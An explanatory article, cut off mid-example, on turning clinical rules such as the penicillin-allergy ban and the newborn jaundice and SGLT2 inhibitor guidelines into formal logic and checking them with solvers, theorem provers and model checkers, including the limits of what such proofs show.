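# Clinical rules as hard constraints on medical AI: how recommendations are checked and what the checks can prove

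## How a clinical rule becomes a hard constraint, and what there is to verify

Clinical decision support is software that advises or warns clinicians or patients about a particular patient's care, or blocks certain actions. Some programs follow rules written by hand. Others rank treatments with statistical models or generate advice with large language models, and nobody can tell by inspecting these models what they will recommend for the next patient. A hard constraint is a rule that no recommendation may break, regardless of what the model outputs. "Do not give penicillins to a patient allergic to penicillin" is a natural candidate because every doctor knows it and breaking it can kill the patient.

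Mathematical tools can prove that software obeys a rule like this for every possible patient. The value of the proof depends on how the rule was translated from English into code, because the English sentence leaves out most of the details needed to execute it.

### Guidelines, labels and the ordering screen

Clinical rules come mostly from two kinds of document, one of which is the clinical practice guideline. Professional societies and national bodies review the research and write guidelines for human readers. Garber and Patkar (2023) point out in *Computer-interpretable guidelines* that the recommendations rest on anything from randomised trials to expert opinion. They give the example of a guideline that calls for a thyroid blood test and an ultrasound scan without specifying whether the doctor should order both at once or wait for the blood result. A clinician makes that choice without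 noticing, but a programmer has to make it explicitly, for everyone.

The other document is the drug label, the official product information for a medicine, which lists contraindications. A contraindication is a condition of the patient that makes a treatment inadvisable, either always (absolute) or unless the benefit outweighs the risk (relative). Regulators have different criteria for listing one. The European Medicines Agency wants labels to include every situation in which doctors must not give the drug for safety reasons, including theoretical ones if the theory is strong, and to list allergy to the drug routinely. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts only known hazards that clearly outweigh any possible benefit, and allergy only where there have been demonstrated cases. *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics* (Andrikyan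 et al., 2022) compared labels for the same 158 drugs in the three countries. The German labels had an average of 11.7 absolute contraindications per drug, the British 9.0 and the American 4.6. A rule set copied from German labels would therefore block a drug for some patients who could receive it under a rule set copied from American labels.

In a hospital with electronic ordering, software can apply the rules by comparing an order with the patient's record when the doctor selects a drug or signs the order. If it finds a problem, it can show a soft alert, which the clinician can dismiss. Going ahead despite an alert is called an override, and overrides are common. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review, cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A hard stop is a block that the clinician cannot dismiss on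 screen.

The literature uses "hard stop" more loosely than that. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* counts a stop as hard even if the prescriber can get past it by calling a pharmacist or a specialist. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, the prescriber only has to respond before moving on, and a click might be enough. Some hospitals go further and remove the order from the menu altogether. Readers of a study reporting that a hard stop worked or did harm therefore need to know which of these the hospital had installed.

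The same choice arises in software that recommends drugs. *A drug recommender system for the treatment of hypertension* describes a program that ranks blood pressure drugs for a patient and labels each with any absolute or relative contraindication. The label alone is a soft alert, but it becomes a hard constraint if it is used to remove drugs from the list.

### The penicillin rule as a formula

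Written in logic, the rule covers every patient p, every drug d and every time t:

Penicillin(d) ∧ Allergic(p, t) → ¬Recommend(p, d, t)

If drug d is a penicillin and patient p is allergic to penicillin at time t, then the system does not recommend d to p at t. A rule written this way is a formal specification. Its logical form has one exact meaning, but "penicillin" and "allergic" are still only names that somebody has to connect to data.

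The first term to consider is "penicillin". HL7, the organisation that publishes the main formats for exchanging health records, also publishes *CDS Hooks*, a standard for connecting outside advice services to ordering systems. *CDS Hooks* includes a sample order for an oral suspension of amoxicillin and clavulanate potassium, with the code 617993 from RxNorm, the American naming system for drugs. The order doesn't contain the word "penicillin", so the software needs a source for the facts that product 617993 contains amoxicillin and that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

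A rule can identify the drugs it covers through a hierarchy of drugs and ingredients. *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* (Lin, Arabandi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a rule about the diabetes drug metformin also fires for the brand Invokamet, because the medical terminology SNOMED CT links the product to its substances through the relation "has active ingredient". A simpler source is a value set, a flat list of every code that counts as, for example, a penicillin. Someone has to keep the list current, and a hospital that changes a drug's code without updating the list can switch a rule off without any error message, as happened at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Someone also has to decide which drugs belong to the class. For years many systems extended the penicillin rule to the cephalosporins, a related family of antibiotics,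 and so kept useful drugs from patients who could have taken them.

"Allergic" is harder, because HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance*, which defines the standard record of an allergy, allows for much more than yes or no. An entry can name a single substance or a whole class. It can be unconfirmed, presumed, confirmed, refuted or entered in error, and it can be active, inactive or resolved. One field records criticality, meaning how likely the allergy is to lead to serious harm, and another records how severe a given reaction was. In the standard's example, moderate trouble breathing has high criticality and a severe rash has low criticality. The entry may also describe an intolerance, a bad reaction that does not appear to be allergic, and HL7 acknowledges that clinicians often cannot tell the two apart.

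The rule "do not give penicillins to a patient allergic to penicillin" is absolute, but its wording does not settle which allergy entries should trigger a block. Under the HL7 standard, recording a reaction asserts only a relative contraindication, and the default criticality is low. A clinician should change it to high only if they judge deliberate re-exposure unsafe, for example after life-threatening anaphylaxis. A programmer who blocks on every active entry therefore turns a cautious note into a ban, while one who blocks only on high-criticality entries relies on clinicians to have filled in the field.

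HL7 distinguishes patients who have no known allergies from patients nobody has asked, and it provides a code for "no known allergy", but the distinction can be lost in practice. Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints*, the documentation for one widely sold record system, says that "not asked" comes back as an empty result. A rule that looks for a penicillin allergy finds none in an empty list, so an unconscious patient whom nobody could ask passes the check just like a patient who has taken amoxicillin safely many times.

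The formula includes the time t because allergy records change. Some allergies are recorded only after a prescription has started, and some recorded allergies turn out to be mistaken. A check run when the doctor signed the order covers only what was on record at that moment.

Finally, the rule needs exceptions. Penicillin is the only recommended treatment for syphilis in pregnancy, so when a pregnant patient with syphilis is allergic to it, doctors desensitise her by giving tiny and then rising doses under supervision until she tolerates it. The current formula forbids this. Adding the condition ¬Desensitised(p, t) before the arrow fixes the problem, but the new name also needs a definition, a code and a place in the record.

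Most rules on drug labels are harder to encode than this one. In their study, Then and colleagues broke the labels down into 3,999 absolute contraindications and judged 26.8% of them unclear to a prescriber (for example, "liver disease" with no indication of which liver diseases) and 62.5% impossible to code, even with algorithms that an expert would have to build. Of the contraindications involving allergies and other immune conditions, only 4.9% were unclear to a human reader, close to the lowest share of any group, but 92.7% were impossible to code, the highest share.

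Schechner, Andrikyan and colleagues (2026), in *Development and analysis of a SmPC-based machine-readable dataset of contraindications*, set out to build machine-readable lists of contraindications for the 688 most prescribed drugs in Germany. They extracted 4,676 contraindications and could code 2,129 of them, or 45.5%. They deliberately excluded any with a qualifier like "clinically relevant", because vague rules produce false alarms. The largest group they had to leave out, 820 entries, was hypersensitivity to the drug itself. Their coding systems covered diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory values, but the penicillin rule probably needs a proper allergy list more than it needs any of those.

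### Languages for writing clinical rules

Since the late 1980s, researchers and standards bodies have designed languages for rules like this. The languages differ mainly in how much of a guideline they can express.

Arden Syntax is the simplest. Each of its units, called a medical logic module, covers one decision and specifies the event that triggers it, the condition to test, and the action to take. The penicillin rule fits this format well. A new antibiotic order triggers the module, which reads the allergy list and sends an alert if there is a match. However, each hospital has to write its own instruction for fetching the allergy list, and that is the part of the rule most likely to go wrong.

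A guideline that runs over weeks needs more than single decisions. PROforma and Asbru describe plans, in which decisions, actions and smaller plans follow one another or run side by side, with conditions for starting and stopping each. Unusually, PROforma treats each option in a decision as a candidate with arguments, which are logical conditions that count for or against it when they are true. Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, used it to build a system for community pharmacists who monitor patients with high blood pressure. Depending on the readings, the program advised urgent referral, a change of medication, or another visit in two, four or eight weeks. PROforma could express all the reasoning they needed, but the team found its notation inconvenient for working with clinicians. They drew the guideline as ordinary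 flow diagrams while working out its content, then translated those into PROforma. This drawback matters because the people who can tell whether an encoding is medically right need to be able to read it.

Clinical Quality Language is the most recent of the four, and it is built around querying patient records. In HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Release 1*, an author names value sets, retrieves the entries that match them and combines the results. The core of the penicillin test might look like this:

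`exists ([AllergyIntolerance: "Penicillin allergies"] A where A.clinicalStatus ~ "Active")`

The language has three truth values, true, false and null, where null means unknown. If a patient remembers only that a reaction happened "in 2014", asking whether it came before 15 February 2014 correctly yields null. But the test above still reports a patient as not allergic when the allergy list is empty or its only entry has no status. "Exists" returns false, not null, for an empty list, and an entry with a blank status (the field is optional) is left out because a blank is not equivalent to "Active".

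Lin and colleagues write that formal guideline languages, including Arden Syntax and PROforma, have seen very little practical use. They attribute much of this to the gap between how rules refer to patient data and how record systems store it. The languages still matter for verification, because a rule must have a precise meaning before anything definite can be proved about it. PROforma, for example, has a precise published semantics that gives each expression one defined value and each step one defined effect.

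### Recommended, may be considered, contraindicated

The formula above has another weakness, which doesn't show in the penicillin rule. Recommend(p, d, t) is either true or false, but guideline authors grade their advice. European cardiology guidelines, for example, sort treatments into "is recommended", "should be considered", "may be considered" and "is not recommended". They grade the evidence on a separate scale, because a panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence.

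If a program has only the values true and false, encoding "may be considered" as true turns an option into an instruction, while encoding it as false puts a drug that might help in the same category as one that would harm. Even "not recommended" is ambiguous, because ¬Recommend is true of both harmful treatments, such as amoxicillin for a patient allergic to it, and irrelevant ones, such as vitamin C for a broken leg.

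A better encoding separates what a doctor must do, may do and must not do. An absolute contraindication becomes Forbidden, and "may be considered" becomes only Permitted. Under two general laws, whatever is required is permitted, and whatever is forbidden is not permitted. "Recommended" still fits awkwardly because it is stronger than a permission but weaker than a duty, since a doctor can have a good reason to do something else. One option is to treat it as a default that a relative contraindication may outweigh, and PROforma's arguments for and against a candidate suit this approach. Another is to give each grade a number and compare the numbers.

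The choice of encoding affects what counts as a contradiction. Suppose one guideline recommends a drug and another states that it "may be considered". If the encoding has only true and false, and "may be considered" is set to false, the two guidelines contradict each other. With an encoding that includes permissions, both guidelines allow the drug but differ in how strongly they support it. A program that checks guidelines for conflicts will therefore report different conflicts depending on the encoding, even when the medical advice is the same.

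Context also makes clinical rules harder to formalise. Nelson and Tuttle, in an abstract in *POSTER ABSTRACTS from Third Annual Public Meeting* (2020), tried to formalise the approved uses given on 1,177 drug labels. A drug and a condition were enough to describe the approved uses of only 516 products, and the rest needed more context.

### Proof by searching for a patient who breaks the rule

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification matches what good medicine requires. Verification tools are powerful and work indirectly.

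A solver, such as the free program Z3, takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and determines whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. To prove that a rule holds for every patient, an engineer adds the condition that the rule fails for some patient, then runs the solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy the conditions, they describe a counterexample, a specific patient for whom the rule fails. If no such values exist, the rule holds for every patient the conditions can describe.

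Two rules are enough to show it. A small program recommends antibiotics as follows:

1. Recommend amoxicillin exactly when the patient has a streptococcal throat infection and no penicillin allergy.
2. Recommend long-term penicillin V exactly when the patient has had rheumatic fever. (The drug prevents further streptococcal infections, which could damage the heart.)

Let S stand for the throat infection, F for past rheumatic fever and A for penicillin allergy. The property to prove is that no patient with A gets either drug. Its negation is that some patient has A and gets at least one of them:

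A ∧ ((S ∧ ¬A) ∨ F)

where ∨ means "or". The part for amoxicillin, S ∧ ¬A, cannot be true when A is true, so what remains is A ∧ F. The solver reports that this is satisfiable and returns values: A true, F true, S false. In plain terms, here is a patient with a penicillin allergy and a history of rheumatic fever, and the program has just recommended penicillin V. Whoever wrote the second rule forgot the allergy.

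The repair is to add "and no penicillin allergy" to the second rule, together with a third:

3. Recommend erythromycin exactly when the patient has had rheumatic fever and has a penicillin allergy.

Erythromycin is not a penicillin, so the negated property now reads:

A ∧ ((S ∧ ¬A) ∨ (F ∧ ¬A))

Either branch needs A to be true and false at once. Nothing satisfies it, and that is the proof.

Three yes-or-no facts describe only eight kinds of patient, which anyone could check by hand. Forty describe more than a trillion, and the possible values of age, weight and potassium level cannot be listed at all. The solver works on the conditions without listing patients, so it can often handle these cases too, but on some problems, especially those involving certain kinds of arithmetic, it returns "unknown".

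The words "exactly when" matter in the second rule. If it said only "if the patient has had rheumatic fever, recommend penicillin V", it would leave open whether the program also recommends penicillin V to other people, and the solver would return counterexamples that the real software could never produce.

Checking consistency is a similar search, this time for a patient for whom one rule requires a drug and another forbids it. If the original second rule is read as a requirement and the penicillin ban as a prohibition, the search again finds the allergic patient with past rheumatic fever.

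The repaired rules can still leave a patient untreated, which the safety property does not check. A search for a patient with a throat infection who gets no antibiotic returns S true, A true, F false, meaning an allergic patient with a sore throat. The proof about penicillin is still correct, because a program that never recommends anything satisfies every rule of the form "never recommend". A rule can fail by allowing harmful care or by blocking care the patient should have, and software can meet a specification that covers only the first error while still making the second.

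If the value set that defines A lacks the code a hospital uses to record penicillin allergies, A is false for every patient there. The theorem is still true, but the pharmacy dispenses amoxicillin to allergic patients, who may die from it.

### Four questions to ask of any such system

It follows that "the system is verified" can mean a good deal or rather little. Anyone judging a clinical constraint has four things to find out:

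1. Does the encoding match the guideline or label, and does the guideline or label match good medicine?
2. Is the rule set consistent, and does it have the stated property for every input?
3. Do the codes and the record describe the real patient?
4. Does every recommendation pass through the rule, and what happens when the rule blocks one?

A solver can determine whether the rules are consistent and whether the stated property holds. It can also help with the encoding, because a clinician who sees a strange counterexample may realise that the rule was wrong, but the clinician has to make that judgement. Audits, allergy testing and asking the patient are needed to check whether the record describes the patient.

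Whether every recommendation passes through the rule depends on how the software is built. In CDS Hooks, an outside service returns its advice as a card. The ordering system may display the card, and the user may accept it, ignore it or dismiss it. An early version let a service mark a card "hard-stop", but HL7 later changed the word to "critical". So even with a perfect proof of the penicillin rule, a service that connects through these cards can at most send a strong warning. Only the ordering system can block an order, and the proof did not cover that system. HL7 also lists outdated patient data among the standard's safety risks, and it requires a service that cannot get the data it needs to return an error. Someone at the hospital then has to decide whether an order goes ahead when the allergy check has failed to run. With a language model, enforcement depends on whether the rule is a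 separate program that inspects each answer or a sentence in the model's instructions, which the model will usually follow.

After a block, the patient still needs treatment. The review of prescribing alerts mentions a trial in which a near hard stop led to clinically important delays in treatment, even though the software worked as designed.

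## The newborn jaundice guideline: proving properties of a guideline

Guidelines also cover what happens after the first decision, such as when to test again, when to give up on a treatment and what to try next. Proving anything about them therefore means reasoning about sequences of events as well as single prescriptions. In the early 2000s, a group of European universities and the Dutch Institute for Healthcare Improvement tried to do this in an EU-funded project called Protocure. In *Protocure*, Balser, Coltell and colleagues describe a guideline as a kind of program, since both are instructions for how to behave in certain circumstances. Methods for proving programs correct might then work on guidelines too.

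*Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2005) describes work on two guidelines that were already in circulation, the American Academy of Pediatrics' 1994 guideline on jaundice in healthy newborns and a Dutch guideline for family doctors on type 2 diabetes. The team did not seek out poor guidelines. Both had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The jaundice guideline was in the US National Guideline Clearinghouse, which had quality criteria for inclusion, and Dutch doctors used the diabetes guideline every day.

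Newborns become jaundiced when bilirubin builds up in the blood. Jaundice often passes without treatment, but high bilirubin levels can harm the nervous system. Doctors may then use phototherapy, in which the baby lies under lamps that help clear the bilirubin, or in severe cases an exchange transfusion, which replaces the baby's blood. The guideline covers this in ten pages of text, with a list of risk factors, two tables and a flowchart.

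### From ten pages to forty plans

The team first rewrote the guideline in Asbru, the plan language mentioned earlier. An Asbru plan has steps and conditions, and it can also have intentions, which are the goals it should achieve. Conditions and intentions can refer to time, for example "between four and six hours after this plan started".

The plan for intensive phototherapy, which is typical, can start if the baby's bilirubin is in the range for intensive phototherapy or if ordinary phototherapy has failed. One of its intentions is for bilirubin to fall by at least 1 milligram per decilitre within four to six hours. If the treatment doesn't work, the plan should abort. A separate plan runs alongside all the treatments and calls for a new bilirubin value every 12 to 24 hours.

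The model of the whole guideline came to about 40 plans and 18 pages, or 30 in Asbru's full format, because the modellers had to spell out every choice the guideline left unstated.

Asbru then needed a formal semantics, an exact account of what each construct does. The team described every plan as a machine that moves between states. A plan is inactive until its parent plan considers it. If its starting condition holds, it becomes ready and then active, and it ends as completed or aborted. If the starting condition can no longer come true, the plan is rejected. When a parent plan allows its parts to run "in any order", only one may be active at a time. If two become ready together, either may go first, so a proof has to cover both cases.

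### Defects found by modelling

The modellers kept a list of every passage that they could not interpret satisfactorily:

| Kind of defect | Jaundice | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 1 | 4 |
| Gap | 10 | 38 |
| Inconsistency | 6 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 2 |

The jaundice guideline's flowchart is ambiguous because it uses "jaundiced", "clinically jaundiced" and "clinically significant jaundice by medical judgement" without defining them or making clear whether they mean the same thing. One of the guideline's gaps is that its warning about a "rapid" rise in bilirubin after 24 to 48 hours gives no figure for what counts as rapid.

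The inconsistencies were mostly between the text, the tables and the flowchart. One was about which babies the guideline covers. It is for healthy newborns, which by its own definition excludes babies with clinical jaundice in their first 24 hours, but it also advises a bilirubin test for babies who are jaundiced in that period. A doctor would do the test, but a program that first checks whether the guideline applies would exit before reaching that advice, so the baby who most needs the test might not get it.

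The researchers found all 61 defects during the Asbru modelling, before they tried to prove anything. Translating the plans into input for a theorem prover then exposed problems in the definition of Asbru, but ten Teije and colleagues write that they cannot strictly credit this step with improving the guideline. They also expect that modelling in a less formal language would find some of the same defects, though fewer. So most of what the researchers learned about the two texts came from writing them down precisely.

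It is less clear how much the defects mattered. Three medical experts reviewed a selection of the results. They considered most of the jaundice problems clinically minor, although one, who also worked on guidelines, thought some were serious because they were signs of careless drafting. The experts judged about half of the diabetes problems very serious, and one of those extremely serious. The paper's abstract says without qualification that the experts found the problems serious, which is stronger than the paper's account of the interviews.

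Modelling a guideline can show that its text is unclear, but it is a poor way to find out whether its advice is good medicine. An earlier paper by Marcos, Berger and colleagues, *Using Critiquing for Improving Medical Protocols*, compared an Asbru version of the jaundice guideline with a paediatrician's decisions on seven test cases. The paediatrician repeatedly asked for the ratio of two forms of bilirubin, which the researchers could not find in the guideline. She also skipped the guideline's advice on changing how the baby is fed, which turned out to be common practice in the Netherlands. The researchers concluded that she had not complied with the guideline in three of the seven cases. Some of these differences might be reasons to change the guideline and others might be mistakes by the doctor, but the researchers could not tell which from the formal model.

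### Two properties in KIV

The team translated the Asbru plans into programs for KIV, an interactive theorem prover. KIV builds a proof step by step from logical rules, and a person helps when it gets stuck. It runs the programs symbolically, with a letter such as b in place of a bilirubin value, so that one proof covers every value. It uses induction for treatments that can repeat without limit, showing that if a property has held so far, it still holds after the next step.

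Properties of this kind need temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added symbols for time. The symbol □ means "at every point from now on". Without the bookkeeping, the intention of the intensive phototherapy plan is:

□ (Active ∧ 4 ≤ hours since start ≤ 6 → fall in bilirubin ≥ 1)

The intention is that whenever the plan is active and four to six hours have passed since it started, bilirubin has fallen by at least 1 milligram per decilitre. Several proof attempts failed and exposed errors in how the team had formulated this intention. KIV then proved it automatically in more than a thousand steps.

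The proof shows only that the plan does not continue a treatment that isn't working. This is worth knowing, but the proof uses no facts about what light does to bilirubin. The property holds because the plan aborts if bilirubin has not fallen enough, so the plan is never active while the intention is failing. Ten Teije and colleagues describe the property as somewhat easy to prove for this reason. The intention was also partly the modellers' own, since the guideline does not state its intentions explicitly and they had to work them out.

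The other property came from outside the project. A committee on the care of jaundiced infants had published criteria for judging the quality of treatment, and one of them allows no more than one bilirubin test after phototherapy ends. If T is the record of the baby's bilirubin tests and a prime marks the value at the next step, this becomes:

□ (Light ∧ ¬Light′ ∧ T = T₀ → □ (T = T₁ ∧ T₁ ≠ T₀ → □ T = T₁))

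Suppose phototherapy stops when the record is T₀. If a later test changes the record to T₁, the record must stay T₁ from then on, so there cannot be another test.

This property failed. In the counterexample, a baby has phototherapy once and then stays under observation for more than 24 hours. The plan that asks for a new value every 12 to 24 hours keeps running, so the baby has two tests. By studying the failed proof, the team found three assumptions that would rule such cases out:

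1. Bilirubin is normal when phototherapy stops.
2. Observation lasts less than 24 hours.
3. Bilirubin is still normal afterwards.

With these assumptions added, KIV completed the proof in thousands of steps. Medical experts reviewed them and concluded that they hold for most newborns. The proof does not determine whether the guideline or the committee's criterion should change. The guideline could list the exceptions, or the committee could relax its criterion, since a second test may be sensible for a baby whose bilirubin is rising again.

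The formalisation and verification took more than a person-year. They required a medical expert, an engineer trained in Asbru and a specialist in KIV.

### Four hundred properties in SMV

A model checker needs much less help. It explores every state that a finite model can reach and either confirms a property or returns a sequence of events that breaks it. In *Verification of medical guidelines by model checking* (2006), Bäumler, Balser and colleagues applied one called SMV to about 30 of the jaundice plans. They checked roughly 400 properties in three and a half hours. About 360 were structural, meaning that any sound set of plans should have them, and 40 were medical. A typical structural property is that every plan ends:

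AG (Started → AF (Completed ∨ Rejected ∨ Aborted))

AG means "at every point of every possible course of events", and AF means "sooner or later, whatever happens".

To make the model finite, the team had to remove time from it. They replaced each timed condition, such as "bilirubin has fallen after four to six hours", with a value that could be true or false at random at each step. The simplified model includes every path in the original, plus some that are impossible. A property that holds on every path of the simplified model therefore also holds in the original. If a property fails, someone has to check whether the counterexample could really happen, which the team reports took little work.

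One genuine counterexample for the intensive phototherapy plan violated the same intention that KIV had proved. In it, bilirubin did not fall within four to six hours, but the plan did not abort.

The printed encodings suggest how both results could be right. In the Asbru plan, a baby whose bilirubin is only in the range for ordinary phototherapy can still get intensive phototherapy if the ordinary kind has failed. But the clause that aborts the plan for lack of effect applies only when bilirubin is in the intensive range, so this baby could stay under the lamps without improving and nothing in the plan would stop the treatment. The program for KIV aborts whenever bilirubin is outside the intensive range, with no exception for babies in whom ordinary phototherapy has failed. It would start intensive treatment for this baby and stop it immediately, so the intention would never be violated.

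If this reading is correct, the KIV proof was valid but the program it was about had its own fault, and a small difference between two encodings of the same plan reversed the result. Bäumler and colleagues found many similar forgotten cases, which they attribute to oversights by the people who wrote the Asbru model. Model checking was therefore mainly useful for debugging the encoding. That matters a great deal if a hospital will run the encoding, but it is less informative about the guideline itself.

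### Redundant drugs and borrowed physiology

The jaundice properties were all about this one guideline. Another strand of the project asked whether a guideline meets requirements that apply to any good treatment, for example that it should not prescribe a drug the patient does not need. Hommersom, Lucas and van Bommel (2008), in *Checking the quality of clinical guidelines using automated reasoning tools*, tried this on a simplified fragment of the diabetes guideline with four steps:

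1. Diet.
2. A sulfonylurea, or for heavier patients a biguanide such as metformin.
3. Both drugs together.
4. Insulin, either alone or with the oral drugs.

Each step applies if the one before it has failed.

Nothing in those steps explains what the drugs do, so no program could tell from them that a drug is redundant. The researchers added the missing physiology as axioms, statements that the prover accepts without proof. They wrote nine, with a physician's help, and note that the same knowledge is in standard textbooks. One of them, slightly simplified, is:

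□ Sulfonylurea ∧ ¬Exhausted → □ More insulin secreted

One axiom is that sulfonylureas make the pancreas release more insulin unless its insulin-producing cells are exhausted. Others describe how insulin and biguanides affect the liver and when blood sugar returns to normal.

A treatment then has to pass three tests. Its effects must not contradict one another, it must provably achieve normal blood sugar, and no smaller set of the same drugs can provably do so. The two drugs in step 3 pass for a patient whose cells are nearly exhausted. The theorem prover Otter produced a 62-step proof that the drugs work together, and a companion program, MACE-2, found counterexamples for each smaller set.

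Step 4 fails if it means insulin plus both oral drugs for a patient whose cells are completely exhausted. Otter could derive from the axioms only that blood sugar becomes normal or too low, so it could not prove that the treatment reaches its goal. Rewriting the axiom to exclude low blood sugar makes the treatment fail the third test instead, because insulin alone then gives the same result.

The criticism of the sulfonylurea seems fair, since the drug stimulates cells that no longer work. But the guideline's advice depends on the assumption that these cells always retain some activity, and if that is true of real patients, the drug may still help. The verdict that the biguanide is redundant, which follows from the same logic, is more doubtful. The researchers would keep it because it can reduce insulin injections from two a day to one. None of the nine axioms covers injections, so the prover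 could not take this benefit into account.

The axioms therefore have to be trusted, along with the encoding and the patient's record. They can be false or leave out something that matters, and the proof will still succeed. They can also contradict one another, in which case anything follows from them. The researchers had to rule this out separately. In an earlier version of the work, reported in *Logic and the Quality of Medical Guidelines*, Hommersom, Lucas and Balser needed about 400 steps in KIV to show that the axioms were consistent, compared with about 50 for the proof about step 3. They did about half of the steps by hand.

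Even an axiom that looks trivial can be wrong. The earlier version uses "exclusive or" to state that blood sugar is low, normal or high. On the usual reading, three statements joined this way are also true together when all three are true, so this axiom alone would allow a patient to have low, normal and high blood sugar at once. The 2008 version adds a clause that excludes this case.

Hommersom and colleagues also proved that blood sugar eventually goes down in every patient treated according to the guideline. No doctor would believe that about real patients, but it follows from the axioms, under which at least one step works in every patient.

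### Patterns and local versions

Pérez and Porres later tried to make the method easier to use. In *Authoring and verification of clinical guidelines* (2010), they drew guidelines as state diagrams, translated the diagrams automatically for the SPIN model checker, and provided a catalogue of patterns for common requirements. To check that one event always leads to another, a user can look up the pattern and fill in the names instead of writing temporal logic.

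SPIN examines each possible course of events separately, so it cannot express some properties. One is "wherever we are in the process, it is still possible to cancel", written AG (EF Cancelled) in SMV's notation, where EF means "on at least one path from here". Checking it requires comparing the different futures that branch off from the same point. In *Reasoning about clinical guidelines based on algebraic data types and constraint logic programming*, Pérez (2019) used Formula to check such properties. Formula is a tool based on constraint logic programming that, like a solver, searches for a case that satisfies the user's conditions. It showed that the property was false for a laboratory guideline for dividing up blood samples, because nobody can cancel once a sample has been fully processed.

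The search covers only sequences up to a length the user chooses, ten steps in this example, so a longer counterexample could exist even if Formula finds none. The translation also does not yet support reasoning about the variables inside a condition, so Formula cannot check a requirement that depends on a bilirubin threshold.

A separate problem is that hospitals adapt guidelines to their own patients, and an adaptation can undo a safeguard. *Using constraint logic programming for the verification of customized decision models* (2017) deals with this for asthma. It keeps the original guideline in one layer and puts local arguments for and against each option, such as a patient's social circumstances or other common illnesses, in another. Constraint logic programming then checks two properties:

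- If the original guideline rules out a recommendation, no local argument can bring it back.
- Every combination of the patient data considered leads to at least one recommendation.

The second property catches failures like the one in the earlier example, which left an allergic patient with a sore throat without a recommended treatment. But neither property stops a local argument from removing a treatment that the original guideline recommends, as long as something else is still recommended. And if the original guideline fails to rule out a dangerous treatment, the adapted version can also fail to rule it out and still pass both checks.

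### When the guideline changed

There is little sign that this kind of verification became a routine part of writing guidelines, although the experts who reviewed the Protocure results thought it especially promising for that purpose. In 2008, Hommersom and colleagues wrote that guideline developers still had no verification methods they could readily use. In 2019, Pérez found that far more effort still went into producing, distributing and computerising guidelines than into improving their quality. The effort required is probably a large part of the reason. A panel of doctors would have to bring in two kinds of specialist for months, and a very careful reader could spot most of the defects they would find.

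The other difficulty is that guidelines change. Balser and colleagues acknowledged that a revision makes the old tests and proofs obsolete. A follow-up project, Protocure II, planned to identify which proofs a change affects and redo only those.

The American Academy of Pediatrics replaced its jaundice guideline in 2004 and revised it again in 2022. Bäumler and colleagues were still checking the 1994 text in 2006, and none of the Protocure papers discussed here describes an encoding of a later version. The 1994 guideline covers babies born at 37 weeks or later, while its successors start at 35 weeks, so the team's proofs don't apply to a baby born at 36 weeks. Anyone updating the proofs would have to start by turning the new text into plans, which is the slowest part of the work and one that researchers have since tried to hand to language models.

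## The SGLT2 inhibitor guidelines: translating text into logic and finding conflicts

*PathWISE* (2026), a paper on converting clinical flowcharts into code, reports that specialists on one project had to co-author 296 clinical rules. Language models can now write the first draft, leaving people to check it.

Faster encoding also makes it practical to compare guidelines with one another. Most guidelines cover one disease, but many patients have several, and advice that is sound for each disease can conflict in the same person. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) used a language model to translate 12 Chinese guidelines into logic, then used the solver Z3 to look for conflicts.

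All 12 guidelines cover SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs that includes empagliflozin and lowers blood sugar by making the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine. Doctors first used these drugs for type 2 diabetes and now also prescribe them for heart failure and chronic kidney disease, so several specialties have written their own guidelines, each with different harms in mind. Diabetes specialists typically tell doctors to stop the drug at signs of ketosis, which can lead to a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Heart specialists are more concerned about low blood pressure.

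### From a sentence to a rule

The model, DeepSeek-V3.1, first extracts the recommendations about drug treatment. It keeps only those that name a group of patients and an action, and use directive wording such as "recommend" or "should". An algorithm then groups similar recommendations, and three "agents" (the same model with different instructions) translate them in turn.

Suppose a guideline recommends SGLT2 inhibitors for patients with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease whose eGFR is between 30 and 45. The eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, and lower values are worse.

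1. The entity agent finds the medical terms and looks up their codes in standard terminologies, including SNOMED CT and RxNorm.
2. The predicate agent turns the terms into conditions that can be true or false of a patient. "Type 2 diabetes" is only a concept, but HAS(type 2 diabetes) is a condition. Other operators cover current medication, past events and measurements, so the kidney test becomes VALUE(eGFR) with a lower and an upper limit.
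3. The rule agent joins the conditions with "and" or "or" and chooses an action from a fixed vocabulary, which includes RECOMMEND, CONSIDER, AVOID, CONTRAINDICATE and STOP.

In shortened notation, the result is:

T2DM ∧ CKD ∧ 30 ≤ eGFR ≤ 45 → Recommend(SGLT2 inhibitor)

The fixed vocabulary keeps "recommended" apart from "may be considered".

### One rule in five was wrong

One of the two authors, who has training in medicine and data science, compared 565 generated rules with the original text. A rule passed only if its conditions and action matched the text exactly. The paper reports that 80.1% passed. It also reports 111 errors, which would make the figure 80.4%, and its counts for the different kinds of error add up to only 109:

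| Kind of error | Rules | Share of 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | 63 | 56.8% |
| Wrong drug or unmatched term | 23 | 20.7% |
| Distorted condition | 14 | 12.6% |
| Wrong action | 9 | 8.1% |
| Unexplained | 2 | 1.8% |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts. The paper gives 19.6% for wrong drugs and unmatched terms, but 23 out of 111 is 20.7%.

Lost context usually means that the model ignored something stated elsewhere on the page, such as a heading. Suppose a section called "Treatment of type 2 diabetes" contains the sentence "Recommend SGLT2 inhibitors to patients with heart failure." A doctor reads the sentence as part of its section, so the rule should be:

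T2DM ∧ Heart failure → Recommend(SGLT2 inhibitor)

A model that works from the sentence alone writes:

Heart failure → Recommend(SGLT2 inhibitor)

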